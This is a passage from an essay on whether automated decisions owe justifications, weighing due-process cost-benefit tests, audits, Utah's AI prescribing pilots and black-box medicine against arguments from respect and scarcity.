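None of this depends on computers, which Josef K.'s court didn't use. Vredenburgh says her argument applies to any institution whose fairness and legitimacy rely on self-advocacy, and that algorithms only make the stakes more vivid. People still disagree about whether software should face stricter demands than an official doing the same job.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. They review evidence that much human decision-making also has transparency problems. Hill rejects their argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, after reducing it to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if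 it is, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. They argue that algorithms need to be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation, and they expect this to matter in fields such as automated transport.

Comparing minds with models leaves out institutions. Nobody may ever know what a clerk was thinking, but a benefits office can say what procedure she followed, what evidence she used, whether she treated like cases alike and who authorised her to decide. Lazar points out that legitimacy depends on these facts, and that officials can supply them without analysing their private motives. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, likewise reject the argument that inscrutable software is unobjectionable because human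 minds are inscrutable too. Requiring the same facts from an office that uses software is not a double standard. The office could in principle supply them, but it will fail if its supplier keeps the software's rules secret or if nobody can work out what they are.

There are still reasons to require more justification for automated power, and one is who holds it. Someone with public authority normally writes a handbook for clerks. COMPAS, a program that informs decisions about whether to detain American defendants before trial, belongs to a private company. Lazar observes that the company's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to focus on one understanding of fairness instead of another. Previously, an individual could have done that only through the proper legislative and judicial processes. So the scale of automated decisions matters more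 when the people who shaped them had no public authority to do so.

Automation can also leave people with nobody to argue with. *Responsibility and automated decision making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out that someone needs to be accountable for a computer system's errors, however accurate it is. Pamuk adds that automating a service such as child protection removes the personal contact through which parents might speak up for themselves. The software's advice is also less likely to make intuitive sense to them. When people follow the advice, they make the system's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

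Putting an official back in charge may not solve these problems. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for generative AI to help decide contested cases, with a human referee revising its document if the referee disagreed. One worry is that referees will rubber-stamp plausible rationales to increase their measured productivity, leaving claimants with fluent reasons that no official had really considered. A rule could guard against this by requiring a named official to defend each justification on appeal. Automation would make the existing duty to give reasons more demanding wherever it hid who held the power or removed the person who used to answer for it.

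### Where power and stakes come apart

Power and high stakes usually go together, as in a prison sentence or the removal of a child, but a small fine involves power without high stakes. Suppose a city uses cameras and software to fine a driver $40 for stopping in a bus lane. The sum is minor, nothing is scarce and the matter isn't sensitive, so Robbins might treat the fine like the bank card that locks by mistake. But the driver cannot opt out of the city's authority, and the city is forcing her to pay. Sarid and Ben-Zvi quote the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that to live under unreasoned administrative authority is to be "a mere object of the law or political power". That objection applies whatever the amount, although Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that inscrutable decisions may sometimes do little moral harm and that other considerations can outweigh it.

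Lazar gives an example on a similar scale. A town uses a computer system to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the constable cannot prove their authority, and Lazar argues that the town has failed to give them any.

Vredenburgh would agree with the stakes-based view about the bus lane, because she holds that the right to explanation does not apply when the stakes are low. This exemption saves money but fits poorly with her account of punishment. A driver who cannot find out the rule has had no chance to obey it, whether the fine is $40 or $4,000. The city would do better to vary how much it provides with the size of the penalty. Every fine could come with the rule, the alleged facts and the legal authority, which cost almost nothing to print, and the city could reserve free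 experts and fuller arguments for larger penalties.

A private deal can instead involve high stakes and little power at the outset. Suppose a wealthy entrepreneur wants to open a second business and has offers from several investors. She picks one whose contract lets its software decide when to withdraw funding, and she pledges her house as security. If the software withdraws the money, she will be ruined. On a stakes-based view, the investor should have to justify the withdrawal because its effects are so severe. On the power view, her claim to a justification is weak because nobody coerced her, justice does not require that she have a second business, and she could have bargained for reasons or gone to another investor. The power view seems more plausible here, provided the investor was honest about the software.

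But Lazar argues that consent counts morally only if people have a reasonable alternative, which is why accepting an online platform's terms does little to legitimise its power. If every investor relied on the same software, choosing between them would not help the entrepreneur much either. Vredenburgh similarly argues that people seeking credit have less need of personalised explanations when banks use different scoring models. The entrepreneur also cannot consent on behalf of her employees, who may lose their jobs.

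The case is harder because the entrepreneur was free to walk away when she signed, but by the time the software decides, the investor may have as much control over her as a government office would. If the test for non-voluntary power applied then, almost any long contract could meet it. It makes more sense to apply the test at signing. The other half of Vredenburgh's test can protect people who need work, housing or basic credit, because they could not reasonably have refused to sign.

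## The view that justifications should be required where they catch enough errors

Some lawyers and computer scientists think reasons are useful mainly because they expose mistakes. They would therefore require reasons wherever the mistakes caught would do more harm than the reasons cost to produce. For example, a city that fines a driver $40 can print its reasons on the ticket for almost nothing, but a hearing with witnesses would cost far more than the fine.

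Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, note that explaining takes time that people could spend on something else. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would also see fewer patients. Newly qualified doctors therefore have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors do not, because they make fewer mistakes for an explanation to catch and their time is more valuable. Doshi-Velez and colleagues discuss explanations, but justifications also take effort, so the mistakes they catch have to be weighed against that effort in the same way.

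### Three conditions

Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society generally obliges people to explain a decision when three conditions hold. The first is that the decision affected someone other than the decision-maker. An investor who loses her own money owes nobody an account of her strategy, but if she loses a client's money, the client may be entitled to one. The second is that there is some value in knowing whether the decision was wrong, usually because someone could compensate the victim or decide better next time. A casino has no reason to ask a winning gambler to explain a roulette bet, since it can't recover the money and knowing the strategy won't help it in future.

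The remaining condition is some reason to suspect a mistake. The inputs may look wrong, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon or a lender never checks an applicant's credit report. The result may look wrong, as when a self-driving car swerves off an empty road. Or people may distrust the decision-maker. Company directors can be tempted to enrich themselves at their shareholders' expense, so society may want them to explain their decisions publicly and in advance, even if nothing seems wrong.

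All three conditions are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If a harm is serious and easy to put right, slight evidence of a mistake may be enough to require an explanation. People might demand an explanation even for a fairly minor harm if they have strong reason to suspect a mistake.

People assessed by software may struggle to meet the requirement for suspicion. A patient whom the health-care algorithm ranked too low had no grounds to suspect anything, because she could not see how it had scored healthier patients. She might have needed the hospital's reasons to form the very suspicion that would entitle her to them. American discrimination law has a partial solution. Someone who alleges discrimination must usually produce evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to explain its decisions. But in jury selection, employment and housing,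 statistics can be enough if they show that the decisions disproportionately exclude people of one race or gender. An audit could provide similar evidence about software, showing where individual justifications are likely to be worth requiring.

Software also changes when the work of justifying a decision has to start. People can usually give some account of a decision afterwards, however unreliable, so they need not spend time on one until somebody asks. A computer system can do this only if its designers made it store the necessary information. A lender that promises reasons on request must therefore pay to keep records of every decision, even if few applicants ask.

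### Loosening the checks in Utah

Utah is treating an AI system rather like a junior doctor. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there of software that prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the software can issue a prescription without an appointment.

The checks loosen in stages, according to a company post quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. The next stage covers up to 500 patients. The software prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the software has passed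 to a human. To move up a stage, the software's decisions must match physicians' decisions 95% of the time, no patient may have suffered a serious adverse event, and the state must approve in writing.

These physicians check the software's prescriptions without asking it to justify them, but the logic is similar. Checking is most valuable while nobody knows how often the software errs, and it takes time doctors could spend on sicker patients. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, asks in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* whether someone with a melanoma would want dermatologists to be busy with basic acne. The pilot also limits the harm a mistake can do by letting the software prescribe only topical treatments.

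A hundred patients can't reveal much about rare harms, though. If the software's prescriptions seriously harmed one patient in 50, there would be about a 13% chance that none of the 100 would be harmed. And because physicians approve every prescription at that stage, a clean record would partly reflect their judgement. The company says it had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. That is better evidence of how often it errs, but a test on past cases cannot show how patients will respond to treatment.

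An earlier Utah pilot shows that people can also disagree about what counts as an error. It lets software from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the programme immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted it. For the later acne pilot, a state official told KSL that board members had helped to develop it. The board also warned that patients who keep refilling a prescription without an assessment could stay on outdated or second-rate treatment for months or years. A reviewer who asks only whether a renewal was safe might never record that as a mistake. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, objects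 that under such schemes human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Less frequent review is the purpose of loosening the checks, and it is reasonable only if the early reviews measured the errors that matter.

### The *Mathews* test

American courts make a similar comparison when they decide how much procedure the government owes people before it takes something from them. In 1972, a man named Eldridge was receiving disability benefits for chronic anxiety and a bad back when a state agency concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled. The agency sent him its reasons and invited further evidence, then ended his payments. Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. The Supreme Court had required such a hearing for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

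Eldridge lost. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) lists three factors for judges to weigh:

- the private interest that the government's action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguards would require.

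On the first factor, the Court observed that Eldridge would receive full back payments if he won, and that disability benefits, unlike welfare, are not based on financial need. On the second, it thought a hearing would add little because most cases depend on written medical reports. On the third, it expected most people to demand a hearing if their benefits continued until they got one. The cost of protecting people who were probably ineligible might then "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

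Eldridge already had the agency's reasons, so the dispute was about a hearing, a much more expensive safeguard. The Court counted the reasons in the agency's favour, since people who know why an agency plans to stop their benefits can direct their evidence at the points it considers crucial. The test therefore supports written reasons more strongly than the result suggests, because they cost less than hearings and can make a hearing less necessary.

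The case also shows how hard it is to measure the risk of error. The parties proposed figures ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%. The higher one was the success rate among people who appealed after the agency had reconsidered their case and turned them down again. The lower one was successful appeals as a share of all denials of benefits, and it left out mistakes that the agency had corrected on reconsideration. Neither measures how often the agency was wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which inflates the first figure, while the second leaves out people who were wrongly refused but gave up. The Court considered such statistics relevant but not decisive. Rechecking a random sample of a piece of software's decisions would be a better way to measure how often it errs than counting complaints.

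Judges seldom put numbers on the three factors, but Richard Posner tried. In the Seventh Circuit's *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee* (1982), he wrote that the benefit of a safeguard is the value of what a person might lose, multiplied by the probability of losing it through government error without the safeguard. The case was about whether a city had to notify owners and hear their objections before towing illegally parked cars. The court did not require this, because an owner usually loses the use of the car for only a few hours and the police rarely make mistakes about illegal parking. A prior hearing would also have forced the city to give up towing, since the car would be gone by the time the city had notified the owner.

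Posner refined the calculation in the Seventh Circuit's *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997), a case about whether police officers who write parking tickets must attend the hearings at which drivers contest them. The average fine was $55. Posner supposed that an officer's presence would cut the chance of a wrong finding from 5% to 2.5%. That would save an innocent driver $1.38 on average, while attendance would take about two hours of police time. Requiring attendance would be worthwhile only if an hour of police time were worth less than 69 cents. Posner admitted that the figures were very rough, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the answer. This calculation is better than the one in *Sutton* because it counts only the errors the safeguard would prevent.

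### A worked example

The same method can be used to compare giving everyone reasons with giving them only on request. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 loans, and 50 of the refusals are wrong. Each wrong refusal costs the applicant $2,000, which they get back if someone catches the mistake. If the lender justifies every refusal, applicants catch 10 mistakes. If it gives reasons only on request, 100 applicants ask and catch six. Which rule is better depends on how much each justification costs.

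| Rule | Justifications | Errors caught | Net gain at $5 each | Net gain at $12 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for everyone | 1,000 | 10 | $15,000 | $8,000 |
| Reasons on request | 100 | 6 | $11,500 | $10,800 |

If each justification costs $5, the lender should justify every refusal, but at $12 it should justify only those that applicants ask about. Justifying every refusal takes 900 more justifications and catches four more errors. Catching those errors is worth $8,000 in total, so the extra justifications are worthwhile only if each costs less than about $8.89. Requests help identify which refusals to justify, because six in every 100 people who ask have a mistake that reasons expose, compared with fewer than one in 200 of the rest.

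The filter fails if asking is difficult. If a confusing form put off half of those who would have asked, and half of the six errors went uncaught, the gain from giving reasons on request at $12 would fall to $5,400. Justifying every refusal would then be better. Fees can have the same effect. In *Van Harken*, a driver who lost at a hearing could go to court, but filing a case cost $200 and the maximum fine was $100. The Seventh Circuit called this remedy illusory.

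Even when everyone who is refused gets reasons, 40 of the 50 mistakes go uncorrected, because most of the people affected do not notice the error or do not challenge it. Free advisers who helped applicants catch another 10 would be worth up to $20,000, which is more than the gain from justifying every refusal.

The table also leaves out any effect on the software. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that a duty to explain may lead companies to choose systems that are easy to explain but less accurate. If the lender switched to a simpler model that wrongly refused eight more people, the $16,000 they lost would cancel the gain from universal reasons at $5. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think society might accept a slightly less accurate loan system in order to check that it does not discriminate, but they would not require an explanation of how a toaster determines that the bread is ready.

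### Severity, reversibility and volume

The more harm a mistake does, the more it is worth spending on justifications. If each wrong refusal cost $4,000, it would be worth spending up to about $17.78 to justify each refusal. But on this view, justifications that never exposed a mistake would have no value, however much was at stake.

Whether a harm can be undone affects when reasons should be given. Suppose that by the time an applicant proves the mistake, somebody else has bought the house she wanted, so the correction recovers only $500 of her $2,000 loss. At $5 each, justifying every refusal would then only break even. The same reasons would have been worth far more before the refusal took effect. So when a harm can't be undone, there is a stronger case for giving reasons beforehand, while there is still time to object, and a weaker one for giving them afterwards. A hospital, for example,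 should explain its choice of kidney recipient before the operation.

Repaying lost money later does not always reverse the harm of going without it. The majority in *Mathews* relied on the promise of back payments, although a final decision took more than a year. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, a lender foreclosed on the family's home and their furniture was repossessed, so Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

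The number of decisions affects which rule is better when part of the cost is fixed. Otherwise, a lender with a million refusals would have a thousand times the costs and benefits in the table, and the better rule would stay the same. If a system for producing reasons costs $30,000 to build and $5 for each use, a lender that justifies 1,000 refusals loses $15,000, while one that justifies 10,000 gains $120,000. This favours requiring justifications for large automated systems and counts against requiring them from small firms. It also weakens the excuse that an agency decides too many cases to give reasons, unless staff have to write each justification by hand.

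Large systems also tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose that 25 of the lender's 50 wrong refusals come from one faulty data source, and that a single successful complaint leads the lender to correct all 25. If half of the errors that applicants catch are of this kind, reasons on request now correct 28 refusals and universal reasons correct 30. Even at $5, reasons on request come out slightly ahead, with $55,500 against $55,000. When errors have a common cause, a few complaints can lead to most of the corrections, provided the institution looks for other victims instead of just paying off the person who complained.

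The answer can also change over time. *Adaptable Due Process* suggests that courts may need to reweigh the *Mathews* factors for welfare, where automated systems now cut off benefits in ways that recipients find difficult to challenge. Many recipients also have jobs they could lose if they missed work for a hearing. Whether a legislature sets a threshold by statute or an agency sets its own rule, someone will have to weigh the factors again as the software and the people it affects change.

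### When it is too late to correct anything

The main objection is that people may be owed reasons even when knowing them wouldn't help correct anything. Suppose a patient dies after software placed her low on a list for a liver. An inquiry finds no mistake, and the hospital has since replaced the software for unrelated reasons. Her family asks why others came first. Doshi-Velez and colleagues' account implies that if there is no recourse for a harm, nothing justifies the resources an explanation would take. Yet refusing to answer the family would seem callous, for the reasons given in the argument from respect.

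Legal scholars have raised a similar problem for the courts' test. Mashaw's *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* argues that *Mathews* focuses on technique when courts should ask which values due process serves. If one of those values is treating people with dignity, a procedure can be worth having even when it does not change the error rate.

A defender of the cost-benefit view could reply that being told why is itself a benefit and should be counted. In the loan example at $12, justifying every refusal would be better if the 900 people who did not ask each valued an answer, apart from any chance of correction, at $3.11 or more. This improves the calculation but only partly meets the objection. The family's claim does not seem to depend on how much comfort the answer would bring, and the hospital could not satisfy it by paying them the equivalent in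 cash.

A better reply separates whether someone is owed reasons from how much an institution must spend on them. American law makes a similar distinction for procedure in general. *Carey v. Piphus* (1978) concerned students whose schools had suspended them without due process, including a boy whose principal had seen him with what looked like a cannabis cigarette. The U.S. Supreme Court called the right to procedural due process "absolute" because it does not depend on the merits of the person's underlying claim. But it also held that students who could not prove an actual injury should receive only nominal damages, a token sum. The right exists even when a proper procedure would have changed nothing, and *Mathews* allows costs to be considered in deciding how elaborate the procedure must be. A school may not skip the procedure even when paying the token sum would be cheaper, so the small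 award does not show that the right is worth little.

On this approach, the hospital owes the family a short, honest account even if the account achieves nothing, and weighing costs against benefits can settle whether it must also pay for an independent expert or a full review of the software. Anyone who takes this approach concedes that catching errors is not the only ground for requiring reasons. The two grounds still conflict if even a short account would be expensive, as it might be if nobody at the hospital understood how the software ranked patients. On the cost-benefit view, the hospital could then be excused from answering, whereas on the argument from respect, there would be a reason not to use that software to rank patients at all.

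## The view that there should be no general requirement

Refusing to use software that nobody can explain can harm people. The software that ranked the liver patients may keep more of them alive than the hospital's doctors could. If so, other patients will die if the hospital drops it to have an answer for one family. Sceptics about a general duty to explain or justify automated decisions take such harms seriously. They still want checks on institutions, but they think that testing software before use and auditing it afterwards usually protects people better than giving them reasons.

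### Treatments that nobody can explain

The best-known argument comes from medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades, and researchers still cannot say why it helps. London says that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine, and thinks that rigorous testing is often a better guide than the theories offered to explain its results. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, but treats London's point as the best objection to that view.

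If a hospital chooses a less accurate diagnostic system because doctors find it easier to interpret, it will miss more diseases and order more unnecessary tests. London concludes that medicine should not put explainability ahead of accuracy where underlying causes are poorly understood. Many members of the public seem to agree. This choice may not arise often, though. Buijsman (2026) notes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that studies have found no clear tendency for more explainable systems to be less accurate.

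London's argument is convincing about explanations, but a psychiatrist can easily justify prescribing lithium without knowing how it acts on the brain. The psychiatrist can tell a patient that trials have shown it to help people with her illness, that the likely side effects are worth risking in her case, and that the alternatives suit her less well. London quotes a more demanding definition from the computer scientist William Swartout, on which a justification shows why a system's actions are reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain". London takes this to include knowledge of causes, which the psychiatrist lacks. But a patient can decide whether to take the drug without that knowledge.

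Evidence from trials may also be less dependable for software than for drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* sets out the rebuttal that a model's performance can fall badly when the data change, even at another hospital in the same city. Someone who accepts London's standard can answer this by asking each hospital to test the software on its own patients and to keep testing it, which requires more evidence but still no reasons for the software's decisions.

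Rationing is a harder case for London. *"Just" accuracy?* accepts that medical knowledge is uncertain, but argues that fair procedure still demands explainability when AI allocates medical resources. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium wants the same thing as the patient, who can stop taking it if it doesn't help. But when two patients need the same bed, an accurate forecast of who will survive does not settle whether the bed should go to the patient more likely to survive or to the sicker one, so the hospital has to argue for one rule or the other.

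### Accurate software and accurate decisions

Durán and Jongsma offer a general version of London's view, which they call computational reliabilism. As Buijsman describes it, people may rely on an AI system's results if a reliable process produces them, even if nobody can say how. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not count as reliable, however well it scored on technical tests, because experts do not regard facial structure as a sign of criminality. This restriction is sensible, but it requires some of the justification that the theory seemed to avoid. To rule out the face program, someone has to judge which considerations are relevant, and that judgement would be a large part of any justification for using it. Experts make this judgement only once, before anyone uses the system.

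Buijsman's own objection is that accurate software does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes settings. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Participants without help were right 55.5% of the time. Those advised by an AI that was right 86% of the time scored only 53.9%, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Trusting software too much can also lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse and spent less time on the task than those with a 75% accurate one.

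It is less clear whether explanations would help. In several studies, telling people which inputs mattered most made little or no difference. A few researchers have had more success with explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check. Spatola gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot to help. People who saw only the chatbot's answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after it became less accurate.

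These results support giving reasons to the recruiter, but they have little bearing on what anyone owes the job candidate. They also matter less where software acts alone, as it does in the later stages of Utah's acne pilot. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better outcomes despite these problems, an argument from outcomes gives no reason to prefer a less accurate but explainable process.

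### Judging systems by what they do

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, asks what people want explanations for. Suppose a bank tells a mortgage applicant that it refused her because she has no long-term loan history. She now knows what to work on before she applies again. To judge whether the refusal was fair, she also has to find out why loan history counts. A long history might be good evidence that someone borrows responsibly, or it might just be more common among affluent people.

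Taylor doubts that institutions can reliably answer such questions. With a complex model, it may be impossible to establish which factors determined the decision. Even if an ideally informed person could do so in principle, that doesn't help the applicant. Taylor also compares asking software for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. The bank does have reasons, but it often keeps them secret. If banks had to explain their decisions, they would face far more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever did. Like Vredenburgh, Taylor accepts a right to explanations only if it is worth this burden.

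Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object to it, whatever produced the pattern. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on whether particular men hate women. People can see what decisions do even when they cannot find out the decision-maker's reasons.

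The comparison with a cloud is a good argument against asking software for motivating reasons, but the applicant can ask the bank for normative ones. The bank could produce evidence that people with long loan histories repay more often, then argue that a lender should care about repayment, without having to trace the model's calculations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) points out that even Vredenburgh's right requires only a high-level account of how inputs relate to outputs. The bank's secrecy is not a reason against a duty to justify either, since the duty would end that secrecy. Taylor herself says that if a secretive company became more open, people could reasonably ask for its reasons.

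A better objection is that justifying decisions is a burden. Justifications take less work than full explanations, because a bank can defend its main criteria once and reuse the argument, but someone still has to make that argument and keep it up to date.

Judging outcomes is also difficult, because people must first agree on what to measure. The health-care algorithm looked fair when judged by patients' costs but not when judged by their illnesses. An auditor who picks one of these measures has to defend the choice, and that defence will resemble a justification of the system. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve fairness or autonomy, and says that a developed proposal would have to show this.

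### When nobody knows the criteria in advance

Cordasco and Véliz's objection to self-advocacy applies more directly to justifications. Other decision-makers who, like the film director, discover their criteria along the way may choose worse if they have to give reasons that outsiders can check.

A university choosing the head of a new laboratory could announce that it will appoint the candidate with the most publications. Anyone could then check the result, but the university might miss the best person. A committee that interviews the candidates with an open mind may choose better but be unable to prove it, and if it has to give checkable reasons, it will be tempted to go back to counting publications. Cordasco and Véliz think that AI systems face a similar trade-off. For instance, a model might predict success better by using patterns that nobody had thought to list, and an employer who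 restricted it to a list of criteria would lose that advantage.

A justification avoids part of this problem because it doesn't have to report how the committee reached its choice. The committee can cite a strength that it learned to value only during the interviews. But reasons that nobody else can test will do little to restrain the committee. "She showed the best judgement" may be true and a good reason, yet the losing candidates cannot check it. Asking for justification instead of explanation therefore weakens this argument less than it weakens the other sceptical arguments. The university could reasonably publish its procedure and the broad qualities it was looking for, which outsiders can check, without having to prove that it ranked the finalists correctly.

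### Superfluous, unobtainable or second best

Karlan and Kugelberg make the most general case against a right to explanation. They consider three versions: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right grounded in public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that such a right is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure the goods its supporters want.

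Each of these criticisms could apply when a benefits office's software stops a claimant's payments. If an independent official will decide her case afresh anyway, the official may find the mistake without knowing how the software made it, so an explanation seems unnecessary. If the result depended on thousands of interacting details, nobody may be able to give her a true explanation that she could follow. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) likewise argues that there is a persistent gap between what a meaningful legal right to an explanation would require and what machine learning can deliver. And if she worries that the office discriminates, an explanation of her own case is a poor way to find out.

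Asking for a justification instead of an explanation greatly weakens only one objection, that explanations are unobtainable. If a claimant asks a benefits office to justify stopping her payments, it can state the legal conditions for the benefit, say which one she fails and give its evidence, without examining the software. If it can't do this, it probably should not have stopped the payments. Opaque predictions are harder to justify. Suppose the office uses a model to select claimants for a fraud investigation. It can argue that fraud is the right thing to look for and that the model finds it better than staff do. But if she asks why it selected *her*, it may only be able to add that the model gave her a high score. That is a justification of sorts, but it gives her very little to dispute. A defender of justification has to accept such answers for some decisions or insist that a person find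 independent grounds before the office acts.

The other two criticisms apply to justifications just as much. A fresh decision by an official might make a letter of reasons unnecessary, and the letter would be no better than an explanation at revealing discrimination. Pamuk's system-level justifications are also open to criticism, since they resemble the higher-level explanations that Karlan and Kugelberg reject. Supporters of system-level justifications have to show that they achieve something that audits and elections do not.

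Karlan and Kugelberg also argue that supporters of the right arbitrarily demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for others in similar areas of social and natural science policy. Suppose a central bank relies on an economic model when it raises interest rates, and a homeowner's mortgage payments go up by $300 a month. Few people would think the central bank owes her a personal explanation of the model. But if a lender's software had put her in a riskier category and added the same $300, many would say the lender owed her one.

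One reply is that the lender's decision depends on facts about the applicant, which she may be able to correct, whereas the central bank's does not. This difference is real but has nothing to do with AI. If a government's flood model puts a homeowner in a high-risk zone and raises the cost of her insurance, she may know that the ground is higher than the map shows. She then has as good a claim to reasons as a loan applicant, even if the model uses ordinary hydrology rather than AI. Karlan and Kugelberg are therefore right about any rule that covers automated lending but exempts the flood map merely because it comes from a scientific agency.

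A government could remove the inconsistency by no longer requiring reasons from the lender or by requiring them from the flood agency, and the argument gives no grounds for choosing between the two. Central banks also publish reasons for their interest-rate decisions, so public policy is not entirely exempt from having to be justified. The comparison suggests that lenders should defend their general rules publicly too, and that whether a person is owed individual reasons should depend on whether the decision uses facts about that person.

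### Audits and the errors they miss

The main alternative is to audit the system. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires bias audits for automated hiring tools, as well as notice that an employer is using one, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An audit doesn't depend on rejected applicants having the time or confidence to complain. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) criticises the right to explanation for depending on individuals in this way. Few people have used their existing right to request the data that organisations hold on them, and even fewer are likely to ask for explanations, according to the paper. Those who do may learn nothing about bias, or learn of it too late to help themselves.

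Audits shift the work to people with better tools, but they also give those people influence. Pamuk worries that technical transparency rules create a group of unaccountable experts, many from private companies, who can evaluate a model or obscure its details. Auditors could become a similar group if the firms they audit choose and pay them. Ordinary people would then have to trust an audit much as they had to trust the software.

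Even an honest audit leaves most individual mistakes uncorrected. Suppose an auditor rechecks a random sample of 500 out of 10,000 loan refusals and finds that 10 were wrong. The auditor can estimate that about 200 of the 10,000 were wrong, but can identify only the 10 in the sample. The other 190 or so applicants still have no loan and don't know they should have had one. The lender may be able to find them if the mistakes share a cause, but probably not if the causes differ, as when one applicant's employer reported the wrong salary and another applicant has the same name as someone who went bankrupt.

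Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified individual decision. British exam results in 2020 suggest what such a case might look like. When the pandemic prevented exams, an automated system calculated grades partly from how each school was expected to perform, and as Taylor notes, students at underperforming schools received lower grades as a result. Suppose one such school has its best student in a decade. An audit might find that the grades were accurate on average. If she receives only a grade, she may assume that someone thought poorly of her work. But once she is told that the school's record lowered her grade, she can object that this is no reason to mark *her* down, and send her coursework as evidence. Buijsman points out that people can agree on the facts and still dispute the reasoning behind a decision, but only if they know what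 that reasoning was.

Karlan and Kugelberg think that such cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. But because the cases are scattered, they are also hard to deal with in any other way. If the exam authority could tell which students its method treated unjustly, it could correct their grades. Because it can't, it has to offer reasons to a much larger group to reach those few. The sceptics' arguments give it grounds for keeping that group as small as possible. For example, it might leave out students whose papers an examiner will re-mark anyway, but it would have to include those whose only grade came from the calculation.

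## Whether scarcity by itself calls for justifications

When something is scarce, giving it to one person means withholding it from another. A transplant service that ranked a patient too low can move her up the waiting list only by moving someone else down, whereas an exam authority can correct one student's grade without lowering anyone else's. Refusing someone a scarce good therefore involves comparing her with other people. If a doctor refuses a patient a drug that the pharmacy has plenty of, the reason can be about her alone, such as that the drug wouldn't help or would damage her liver. If two people need the last dose, it may be true that it would work for both. The one who goes without wants to know why the other person got it, and the doctor can't explain that using only facts about her case.

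Scarcity alone doesn't create a duty to justify a decision, as the sale of the last seats at a concert suggests. But when a justification is owed because of the stakes or the power of whoever controls the supply, scarcity makes it harder to give. The justification has to compare people, and a hospital, for example, can rarely tell a patient much about the person chosen instead, because that person's medical records are private. It can explain how it compares patients, why it compares them that way, and where this patient ranked.

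### The kidney queue

Babic and colleagues imagine 100 people waiting for kidneys. The 50 White patients are in their fifties and in poor health, and the 50 Black patients are in their twenties and in good health. An algorithm puts every White patient ahead of every Black patient. Tom, who is Black and 57th in the queue, asks why. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place.

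This queue has a more obvious defence than they allow, based on need. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) draws on the political philosopher Jon Elster's study of how institutions ration goods. An institution can favour whoever is worst off beforehand (greatest need), whoever will be best off afterwards (best outcome) or whoever will gain the most (greatest improvement). If the patients in poor health would die sooner without a kidney, a rule of greatest need produces exactly this queue without considering anyone's race. The other two rules would probably favour Tom, who is likely to live longest with a new kidney and may gain the most years from it.

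So the hospital would have to tell Tom why need should take priority. Das reports that transplant services commonly put sicker patients first, even though treating people earlier might save more years of life, partly because it harms society if people feel that it could abandon them. Tom might reply that a man of 25 who spends ten years on dialysis has some reason to feel abandoned too. He could also ask, as in the flu case, whether the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Only an audit could show whether it does.

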